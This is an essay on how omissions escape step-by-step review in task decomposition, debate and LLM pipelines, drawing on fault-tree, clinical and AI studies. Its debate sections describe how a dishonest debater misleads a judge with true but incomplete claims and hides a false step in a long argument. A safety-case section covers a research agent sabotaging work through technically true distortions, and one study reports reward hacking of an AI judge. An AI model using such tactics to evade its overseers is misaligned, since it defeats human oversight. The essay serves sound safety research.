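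The same Ought employees wrote both the claims and the trees, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to pick claims that suited a depth-2 tree. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how step-level checks would perform on claims from elsewhere, such as a company's case for its own product. The two worked examples are probably more useful than the scores, because they show how people missed a particular omission while examining the step where it occurred.

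### A car that will not start

Ought's judges had no prompt to think beyond the material in front of them. An older experiment on *fault trees*, the diagrams that engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes, gave people such a prompt by including a line for every cause not listed. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes this study, which the same three researchers had published in 1978. In a fault tree for radioactive waste buried in a salt mine, for example, waste might escape through groundwater, which might get in through a badly sealed shaft or because somebody drilled there by accident.

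The experimental tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "All Other Problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by starting failures and estimated how many fell into each category. One group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the categories shown probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

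One pruned tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students who saw the full tree had attributed 39.0% of failures to those three branches and 7.8% to "all other problems", so students who saw the pruned tree should have attributed the sum, 46.8%, to "all other problems". They attributed only 14.0% to it. That left 86% for the three causes still shown, compared with about 53% among students who saw the full tree.

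The researchers repeated the study with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. They took the share that these mechanics should have assigned to "all other problems" from the answers of 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree.

| Who judged the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
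| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but the mechanics did somewhat better than that suggests. They gave the catch-all category about half the share it should have received, compared with 30% for students with the same pruned tree. The groups were small, but later experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less prone to this "pruning bias", though they still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

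One objection is that the "share due" is only what other people estimated when they saw the full tree, and they may have been wrong too. Faced with seven lines to fill in, people might assign some failures to every line, including causes that hardly matter. The data show signs of this. Students with the full tree blamed mischief for 5.1% of failures and the battery for 26.4%, while mechanics with the same tree said 2.5% and 41.0%. So part of the gap could come from people overrating the branches in the full tree.

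Given this objection, the experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which causes someone chose to draw, but it doesn't measure how many failures the missing branches cause. That dependence alone is a problem for a reviewer who has only the list.

A second study found the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged it less likely that the car would fail to start. Underestimating risk in this way is dangerous when the diagram is meant to show whether a plant or an aircraft is safe. Slovic and colleagues list real cases in which experts missed a route to disaster. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy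 vital controls. Engineers could have analyzed each cooling system or control correctly and still missed both dangers, which came from how the parts were connected.

The "all other problems" line is close to the "nothing else" claim that the hospital committee could have added to its case for pump B. People in the fault-tree studies had that line to fill in and a warning that the list was probably incomplete, but they still trusted the list too much. A committee that writes down "no other fact makes buying B a mistake" may likewise rate the claim as nearly certain because no other fact comes to mind.

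### Why the missing causes get too little

The result has at least three possible explanations, with different consequences for reviewers. One is *availability*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who doesn't see the word "ignition" may not think of faulty spark plugs, and so doesn't allow for them. Another is ambiguity. Someone might think of a faulty starter motor but file it under "battery" because the symptoms look alike and they see no better heading. The third is credibility. Readers may reasonably assume that whoever drew the chart included the main causes, so that only minor ones remain for the last line.

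Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested credibility, availability and ambiguity as explanations for the underestimation. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, watched people come up with causes to isolate availability, and had people sort causes into categories to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad threat to the accuracy of the estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem whenever the designer of a tree couldn't remove it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimation to credibility. This counts against the view that people were simply making a sensible inference from a misleading chart.

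Telling reviewers to distrust a list's author probably won't help much by itself, because distrust doesn't bring any particular missing cause to mind. The experiments fit the example of the cook who remembers a guest's allergy only on reading the word "walnuts". Most of the students surely knew that cars have an ignition system, but they still assigned too little probability to ignition problems when the chart omitted them.

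Experience can also narrow what comes to mind. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied flood-plain residents in the early 1960s. The managers he described did not worry about losses greater than those from recent floods, and people had trouble imagining a flood that had never happened. Likewise, a nurse who has never seen a pump alarm fail may not ask about alarms, however long she has worked on the ward.

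Reminders can also mislead. Slovic and colleagues note that talking about an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Scientists who publicly raised remote risks from recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, soon regretted it as speculation grew. A reviewer who receives a long list of things that might be missing may therefore overrate some of them and raise false alarms, the opposite of the misplaced confidence that the pruned fault trees produced.

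### Physicians and planted errors

Ought's judges and the fault-tree participants both gave too little weight to what was missing. Neither experiment shows that omissions are harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, because neither planted ordinary mistakes for comparison. A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues included both kinds of error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. The physicians edited the replies and sent them in a simulation.

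Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth case, a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the draft gave generic advice about a stomach virus. The first two errors are wrong statements, while the other two are closer to omissions because the drafts didn't mention a danger they should have raised.

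At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Five noticed the error in the reply about the child. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, so most did not realize how much they had missed.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians in this study caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. In their own tests, AI judges found added or altered content much more easily than omissions. Fox and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is specific to AI judges and not a feature of reviewing in general.

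Fox and colleagues call the comparison indicative only, and the small sample justifies their caution. If two of the four errors were omissions, the 20 physicians had 40 chances to catch an omission and 40 to catch another error, so detection rates of a quarter and a third would differ by only about three catches. With so few errors, one unusually subtle typo or one unusually obvious symptom could create a gap or hide one. A huge difference in detection between the two kinds of error is unlikely for this task, but there could easily be a moderate one.

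The reply about the child also did more than leave something out. It gave a wrong explanation, a stomach virus, which a physician could dispute on reading it. The hospital committee's file on pump B, by contrast, contains only three true answers. Ought's judges were in a similar position to the committee at the top step, where the question told them to take the subclaims as true.

Flaws were also rarer in the physicians' task than in Ought's. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, while about half of Ought's claims were false. Biro and colleagues suggest that the run of good drafts may have dulled the physicians' attention. Someone who audits a thousand steps of a mostly sound decomposition is in a position more like the physicians' and may get careless for the same reason.

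### Reviewers who hold the source

The reviewers also differed in what they could look at. The physicians had the patient's message next to the draft, so they could find omissions by checking whether the reply dealt with each point in the message. They also knew from their training which symptoms are dangerous. The fault-tree participants could compare the chart only with their memories of cars. Ought's judges knew little about the film and couldn't see the review, so they could learn that one of the activists had finished college only if a rebuttal happened to quote that detail.

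People find many omissions when they have the source and are asked to look for errors. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, medical residents played the doctor in scripted visits, and AI scribes, which are programs that write up consultations, drafted the notes. The residents then checked the 44 drafts for errors, each reviewing only visits they had just taken part in. Fox and colleagues report that across three published human audits of AI-written notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of errors. Audits like these count only the errors that reviewers noticed, so the number of omissions they missed is unknown.

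Omissions may be harder to spot than mistakes, even with the source at hand. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to catch, because a reviewer has to notice something absent instead of correcting something present. This seems at odds with the physicians' equal rates, possibly because the planted errors in the message study were conspicuous omissions with serious consequences, while the facts missing from clinical notes are often small.

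None of these studies showed the same omission to some reviewers with the source and to others without it. The gap between Ought's judges and the physicians could therefore come from access to the source, from medical training or from the errors themselves. Giving every reviewer the source would work for a one-page Ebert review, but task decomposition is meant for cases where the source is too long or too technical for one person. In other cases, no document contains the needed information. For example, the hospital could give a reviewer every paper the committee has on pump B, and none would mention the monitors on the ward.

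## Debate trials: an opponent who may object to the breakdown itself

A reviewer who has never heard of the ward's old monitors could still learn about them from someone who knows about them and benefits from pointing them out. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, applies this idea to supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Training rewards the copy that the judge prefers, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

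The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Each debater supports an answer with a few subclaims, one debater picks a subclaim to dispute, and the next round deals only with that. After several rounds the dispute should be small enough for the judge to settle, and whoever wins that last point wins the debate. Elizabeth Barnes, who studied debate with human players at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the debaters choose which subclaim to dispute because they know which one is false, while a judge who doesn't understand the subject would be guessing.

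An opponent can also raise a problem that nobody listed. In an example Barnes gave Filan, one model recommends a holiday destination and the other points out that the traveler's passport won't be ready in time. A lone adviser might not mention the passport. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), when a single human adviser argued for an answer before a judge, many of the judge's errors arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence.

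### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

*Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate trials held at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles that need little mathematics. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

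In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from weak points, and even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable. The team therefore moved to fixed rounds. Each debater made two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters, and the next round addressed a single disputed point.

The dishonest side also used a tactic that fixed rounds don't stop. It often broke the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but led, within that breakdown, to the wrong answer. One of the puzzles, for instance, asks what happens to the water level in a tub when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same. A dishonest debater could say that it falls, because part of the cube is air, the air escapes, and meltwater takes up less room than ice. All three claims are true, but they leave out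 the fact that a floating cube displaces exactly its own weight of water, so the meltwater fills exactly the space the cube occupied below the surface.

An honest debater who must dispute one of the three claims has no false one to choose. In a debate about pump B, the dishonest debater would say "buy it" and offer the committee's three subanswers. If the honest debater disputes the pump's accuracy, the next round is about accuracy, the engineer's tests settle it, and the dishonest debater wins the whole debate. The same happens if the honest debater disputes the price or the training. Narrowing the dispute to one subclaim helps the judge when a subclaim is false, but here the only error is in the breakdown, and narrowing moves the debate away from it. Barnes and Christiano call this problem "misleading implications" in *Debate update*, a December 2020 report on the same line of work.

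### Making the breakdown itself open to dispute

Their remedy adds an item to every round that isn't a subclaim. Each argument also includes the question "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?", and the debaters can choose it as the subject of the next round. Barnes and Christiano call this *meta-debate*. Combined with their other rules, it would handle the pump like this:

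1. Both debaters answer the parent question at the same time, each with their own subquestions. The dishonest debater says "buy" and lists price, accuracy and training. The honest debater says "don't buy" and asks whether B's alarms reach the nurses' station, answering that they don't.
2. Each debater may propose a different answer to the other's subquestions. The honest debater accepts all three of the dishonest debater's answers. The dishonest debater could deny the alarm problem, but a quick test on the ward would expose the lie, so suppose that this debater accepts it too.
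3. The debaters now agree on every subanswer and still disagree about the purchase. The extra question turns that disagreement into something they can debate.
4. The honest debater gives up a small part of their score to make the extra question the subject of the next round, and argues there that a blocked line could go unnoticed all night and that a lower price doesn't make up for that.
5. The judge decides this one issue, and the winner takes the debate.

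The payment in the fourth step discourages dishonest debaters from repeatedly searching a sound argument for faults, because they lose a little each time. Honest debaters who have found a real fault earn the payment back by winning.

Taken literally, the extra question is only a step-level check, because it takes the round's questions and answers as given. If the honest debater hadn't mentioned alarms, the round would contain three correct yes answers, and a careful judge would still put the chance of a good purchase at 0.86. The extra question is enough to catch missing support, because the listed answers then plainly don't justify the conclusion. To catch a missing defeater, someone also has to bring that fact into the debate. The honest debater can do that here because both sides write subquestions.

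The 2019 rules had dealt with the problem by letting debaters object to "the overall structure of the argument" as well as to particular claims. The other side could concede an objection, which then became part of the argument, or challenge it, and the next round could then be about that objection. At the end, the judge decided whether the claim with the objection attached was more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. To make it harder for the honest debater to win, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue. Under that rule, an honest debater does best to raise the objection about the alarms and no weaker ones, because the opponent could choose to pursue a weaker one instead.

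In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four) and supports this by adding two primes "between 5 and 10" to the three up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 qualifies. If it includes 5, the count is right but the sum counts 5 twice, and the honest debater can object to the breakdown itself. To find out which is meant, the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved just after it wrote the claim, before it could know where the attack would come. The team calls this cross-examination.

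Ought's second expert could respond to a misleading tree only by quoting the review. A debater can say in plain words that the list is missing an item and name that item. This claim is specific enough to check, so a debater who falsely reports an omission can lose the debate.

### How far the evidence from the trials goes

All this rests on the researchers' observations of what dishonest debaters tended to do. They don't count how often it happened or how often a new rule stopped it. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work and that "fiddling around" was closer. The researchers tested mostly among themselves, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. In August 2020, Barnes was still looking for outsiders who would try to break the rules, and expected a first pilot to reveal flaws in the setup.

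The trials are still useful for finding weaknesses. A single debate is enough to show that true claims can mislead under a given set of rules, but showing that a remedy works takes many debates against people trying hard to beat it. The team hadn't reached that stage.

### What the opponent has to know and explain

An honest debater can raise the alarm problem only if they know about it. Debate aims to draw out what a model already knows, and in training both debaters are usually copies of the same model. If the model has never learned which monitors the ward uses, neither copy will mention them.

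This affects how much a judge can conclude from an opponent's silence. The 2019 team told judges to assume that a claim had no obvious fault if nobody had objected to it. But silence, like a question missing from a list, is reassuring only if the person would have raised the problem had there been one. If the opponent knows nothing about alarms, the judge's estimate for pump B should stay at 0.86 even though nobody objected.

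The opponent also has to explain the objection to the judge. In the physics trials, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could include or exclude the air in the ice, and debaters limited to 250 characters often couldn't make the difference clear. A larger limit doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models on math problems using rewards from an AI judge. When they trained a single model directly on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training by debate reduced this problem. But without a word limit, the critic won by writing at length, which the judge favored. Limits of up to 150 words stopped that but left too little room to explain subtle errors. A missing consideration may need more room than most errors, because the critic has to introduce a new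 fact and show why it matters.

### When a false step exists but nobody can find it

Barnes and Christiano's main finding is a different weakness, which they call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The argument does contain a false step, but neither debater can tell which one.

A debater who has to defend a false claim *F* can pick a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then argue that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. One of these two steps must be false, because a true *A* can't imply a false *F*, but an opponent who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which step to dispute. The debater then splits both steps in the same way, giving four steps of which one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, one step in 1,024 is false, and an opponent who guesses at every split finds it in about one debate in a thousand.

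The judge then hears one debater say that the argument is sound and the other say that it has a mistake somewhere. The judge can't side with the second debater on that basis, because a dishonest debater can make the same claim about a long argument that is sound. Barnes and Christiano thought that arguments with hidden mistakes were possible for all the physics questions they had studied, and they had no fix. They concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search or that would take many flaws to overturn. Barnes later told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown in experiments that debaters could make arguments with hidden mistakes at will.

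Checking all 1,024 steps would reveal the false one, but checking every subanswer about pump B would reveal no error, because all of them are true. The honest debater in the pump case knows exactly what is wrong and needs only a rule that allows them to say it, which meta-debate provides. Such a rule wouldn't help the opponent in the 1,024-step case, who doesn't know where the mistake is.

The two problems can occur together. If one step among a thousand lacks a subquestion, an opponent may be sure that the final conclusion is wrong without knowing which step caused the error. Every step comes with its own extra question about which answer is better, but the opponent doesn't know at which step to use it.

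A newer form, *prover-estimator debate*, is meant to counter obfuscated arguments. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then pursues the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong. An estimator that can't locate the flaw can spread its doubt over all the subclaims. One requirement of the theory is that small changes in these probabilities don't flip the conclusion. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models to play this game on questions about long texts and found that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped making informative arguments. The models started from a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, very small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

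### AI critics often accept the proposer's breakdown

Human debaters in the OpenAI trials knew the right answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with a critic that had to work out the answer itself. One AI model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, chose whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

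Critics agreed with a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all debates. Because most solutions were right, this range understates how often critics missed a fault when there was one. The table recalculates the figures as shares of the wrong and right solutions.

| Critic | Task | Wrong solutions it endorsed | Right solutions it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 51% | 3% |
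| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 27% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 37% | 16% |

The critics rarely raised false alarms, but they endorsed between about a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions. An AI model that reviewed the transcripts labeled 85% to 100% of these endorsements as what Elasky and colleagues call *frame inheritance*, in which the critic accepts the proposer's rule, breakdown or idea of what the solution should do, and checks the work against that instead of the original problem. The labels are somewhat uncertain because no person spot-checked them, and the review did not cover the critics in the weakest pairing. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on a critic to object to the breakdown, because these critics were free to object and mostly accepted it.

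A good objection can change the judge's verdict. In one problem, a program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) whose branch sizes added up to a given total, or report that none existed. The program accepted some totals that were too small to be possible. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found them correct, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked out that a tree with three points can't have a total of 3 and rejected the program.

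Judges can also dismiss a correct objection. In another debate the critic noted that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the code had a special case for zero and approved the program with 99% confidence. Debate improved the judge's verdicts over hearing only the proposer in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and judges tended to summarize what it had said instead of checking it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same researchers, adds a mathematics test and concludes that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

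Elasky and colleagues suggest requiring judges to compare the proposer's framing of the problem with the critic's before giving a verdict, but they haven't tested this. The requirement would resemble the extra question in meta-debate, and it would work only if the critic had a framing of its own. The debate tests also used code and logic puzzles, which have definite right answers, so they don't settle how often critics would notice a missing consideration in a purchasing decision or a research plan.

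### Missing considerations in the debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might one day argue that an AI research agent trained by debate won't sabotage its work. They treat debate as a practical substitute for an ideal but impractical process that would build every possible breakdown of a claim into subclaims, follow each one to the end, and ask human judges about every final point. That process would raise the alarm question because it would cover every breakdown. Real debaters follow only one path, so the argument depends on them finding the considerations that the full process would find.

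Buhl and colleagues also require a side claim explaining why the subclaims are adequate wherever they don't logically imply the claim above them, much as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. One side claim in their own argument is that they have identified all the ways the agent could cause unacceptable outcomes, which they propose to support with threat modelling and expert input. As with the committee's "nothing else" claim, its strength depends on how good that search is.

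The sketch is weaker on omissions in the agent's work. Before anyone uses a research paper the agent wrote, a checking model would debate questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. A paper that reports three experiments accurately and leaves out a fourth that reverses the conclusion would pass that test. The checker might also ask whether the paper is informative relative to the original question. That is a better test for omissions, but an informative paper can still omit the decisive result. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that such debates might miss poor framings and claims that are true but subtly misleading. They suggest that debating the agent's individual actions while it prepares the paper would reduce the risk somewhat, and they list slow sabotage through misleading but technically true statements as an open defeater. Their partial answer is to reset the agent's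 data center after each project, to give it fewer chances to coordinate small distortions over time. They also assume that a debate protocol can avoid obfuscated arguments, and say that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

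## Language-model systems that answer by subquestions

A debate exposes an omission only if the opponent notices it, but systems in which language models split up a task and combine the results can record every intermediate answer. Their developers could therefore often trace where a needed fact was lost and why no later step revealed it. The best-known examples, from 2021 to 2023, used models that were weak by current standards, but many of the omissions came from how the developers had divided the task.

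### Summarizing a book in layers

OpenAI wanted to train a model to summarize whole novels. People took more than 12 hours on average to read one, so collecting ratings of whole-book summaries would have been very slow. To avoid this, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) split the task into smaller ones. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The model then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, typically after four rounds.

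People compared alternative summaries at each level, and the model learned from their preferences. Their guidelines said a good summary should leave out nothing more important than what it included, but they judged each summary only against the text it directly summarized. At the second level, that text was about a dozen passage summaries. If one of these had left out a threat that later explains a murder, the person judging could not tell, and a second-level summary without the threat deserved full marks for coverage. Asking reviewers to check for omissions isn't enough if they see only the previous step's output.

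Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 recent books and rate its finished summaries. These ratings were significantly lower than those for any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to errors accumulating from level to level.

Not all of those errors were omissions. The most common complaint was that the model mixed up characters, and the second most common was that it missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, although another of the model's summaries of the book opened with his election.

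Some omissions didn't require a bad step. A novel may convey growing resentment through small hints in many chapters. Each chapter summary correctly omits its hint, and the theme is lost. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of something revealed 200 pages later.

The model also misread passages that the surrounding text would have made clear. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. Like Ought's quotations about the "kids" and "brats", the passage supports the wrong reading on its own.

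A small test suggests that some of the lost information was recoverable. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and reran the whole summarization process with the question included at every step. The final text gave the correct answer to 29 of them, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries. The totals mean little, because the researchers marked the answers themselves and many questions in the dataset seemed to belong to a different book. The improvement is still plausible, since a model given the question can keep a detail that would otherwise look trivial. However, every new question requires another pass through the entire book.

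Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this scheme for novels. The problem remains when the material is too large for one model or person to take in.

### Tracing wrong answers with an answer key

After its film-review experiment, Ought built Elicit, an AI research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. Elicit originally used a ranking program to pick the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and a language model then answered from that paragraph alone. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues describe how they improved this method. They ran it on papers for which they already had correct answers and traced wrong answers through the record of intermediate steps to find the step that failed. Then they changed that step and tried again.

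One task was to say whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. The original method got 14 of 48 cases wrong, and all 14 were trials that had used one. Each time, the ranking step had missed the clearest evidence of the placebo in the paper, and in 10 cases it had found no evidence of one. In those 10, the answering step would have passed a step-level check, since a careful reader of the same paragraph would also have found no placebo.

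The repaired version asked the question of every paragraph and combined the answers. It also listed the groups of participants in each trial and asked whether any had received a placebo, but according to the records, almost all of the improvement came from questioning every paragraph. Once the researchers knew what was missing, even a simple search for words such as "placebo" did nearly as well, at 94%.

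| Task | Cases | Original accuracy | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Missing passages account for only some of the errors in the table. On the question of how well participants kept to the treatment, the original method wrongly reported 51 times that the paper lacked this information, and all 51 errors came from the ranking step. But when the researchers supplied the right passages, accuracy rose only from 53% to 77%. So missing passages explain about half of the errors on this question, and the rest arose when the model wrote its answer. Some of the gains in the last two rows come from giving the model worked examples.

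This method starts from a wrong final answer, so it needs an answer key to identify that answer as wrong. Reppert and colleagues say that they always had the correct answer available. Without it, they would have learned very little from the answer "the paper doesn't say". Papers gave the information for only 56 of the 135 groups of participants, so that answer was correct more often than not, and the record looks the same whether it is correct or wrong.

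A repair can still help with questions that have no answer key. Reppert and colleagues developed their method on clinical trials, and it also worked on language-processing papers. The hospital could likewise review its past purchases, notice that several it regretted involved alarms, and add a question about alarms for future purchases. This would not reveal a fault that no past purchase had shown. Reppert and colleagues expected language models to eventually do most of this debugging, but a model would also need a way to tell which final answers were wrong.

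Checking evidence piece by piece can also create an omission. Many systems now search for documents before they answer, and some filter the results by judging each passage separately. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) shows why such a filter struggles when a question takes two steps. In one case, the paragraph containing the answer is about Shirley Temple, whom the question never names, so its relevance is clear only to someone who has read the other paragraph. Even when given the correct answer, a checking model scored only 0.68 at recognizing paragraphs that contained it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this case, decomposing the question into its steps repaired the filter.

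### When the model fills the gap itself

In Elicit, a missing passage led to a wrong answer, which could at least prompt someone to look for the gap. A model that already knows the missing fact may answer correctly anyway, leaving no reason to look.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answers. The model split each question into subquestions and answered each one in a fresh context that did not include the original question. A final prompt then gave it the original question, the answer choices and all the subanswers. For example, to decide whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, it asked what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is.

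This method answered 81.8% of 1,200 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 86.0% when the model reasoned step by step in a single context. But its answers depended more on the written steps. When the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning, the final answer changed in 33.6% of cases, compared with 9.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

In the remaining two thirds or so of cases, a planted mistake made no difference. Some of those mistakes probably didn't matter to the question. In other cases the model may have relied on what it already knew, since it scored 79.7% with no written reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also noticed that the subanswers sometimes supported more than one choice, and the model could still pick the right one.

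Suppose the model had left out the subquestion about the size of a kangaroo's pouch. The remaining subanswers would establish only that Scooby-Doo is a large dog, not whether he would fit in the pouch. The model would probably still answer no, because it has learned roughly how big kangaroos are. Someone reading the steps would see sensible subanswers followed by a correct conclusion. The omission would matter if the question were about an animal that didn't appear in the model's training data.

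Filling gaps from memory also introduces errors. When Wu and colleagues' model summarized a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, it included characters who appear only in the main books. When they gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many characters renamed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Renaming is an easy way to catch this error, because the old name can't have come from the text.

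Models that know more need the steps less. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions that each require several facts, using human-checked decompositions. Weaker models often gained a lot. On one set of questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 45.5% to 72.4%. But GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models gained little or got worse. On the hardest set, GPT-5.1 fell from 53.9% to 46.1% when it had to answer one subquestion at a time.

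The stronger models sometimes answered a question correctly when asked directly but incorrectly when they went through the steps. Asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. Going through the steps, it correctly identified California but then named the wrong building. When GPT-5.1's direct and stepwise answers differed, the direct answer was correct in 17.6% of cases, the stepwise answer in 15.3%, and neither in 67.1%. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that some correct direct answers come from shortcuts.

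A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the listed steps are enough to reach it. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study and, if they learned more in training, will probably hide more gaps. Developers can instruct the model that combines the subanswers to use only them, as Madhwal and colleagues did in one of their set-ups, but the instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

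### Rebuilding the answer from the steps

One way to test a decomposition is to give the subanswers to someone who knows nothing else and see whether they reach the right conclusion. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser version of this test to mathematics and date problems with known answers. A strong model splits each problem into steps. For example, to find a woman's daily earnings from selling eggs, it calculates how many eggs she uses, how many are left to sell and how much money they bring in. The model then writes versions of the problem in which the first step is already solved, then the first two, and so on. An and colleagues keep a problem only if the strong model reaches the known answer from every version. This filter removed about 11% of grade-school problems, 22% of date problems and 41% of difficult mathematics problems.

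They also report separate scores for step coverage, which measures how fully the steps capture the reasoning a problem requires. These scores ranged from 87.5% to 99.3%.

The filter is good at catching wrong intermediate answers. It is less reliable at catching missing steps, because the strong model is given the rest of the problem and can do a missing step itself. A strict version would provide only the subanswers, so it would detect the missing step. For example, someone who knows how many eggs the woman uses and what each egg sells for, but not how many are left, can't work out her income.

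The test doesn't detect a missing defeater. Someone who knew only the three yes answers about pump B would decide to buy it, so the rebuilt conclusion would match the committee's. The test would expose the error only if the tester compared the rebuilt conclusion with the true answer, "don't buy", and a committee that already knew that answer wouldn't need the test.

Benchmarks have true answers, so in principle they could expose missing defeaters, but An and colleagues' problems involve arithmetic, algebra and calendars, where the steps are deductive and can't have any. High scores on such problems are therefore weak evidence of how complete a decomposition would be for a purchase, a diagnosis or a research plan.

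### Comparing the steps with a reference list

Other studies score a decomposition against a list prepared in advance. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) had models turn claims into questions for fact-checking. An AI judge then decided whether the questions addressed each subclaim on an existing list. Questions from OpenAI's o4-mini covered 89.2% of the subclaims, and those from QwQ-32B covered 87.4%.

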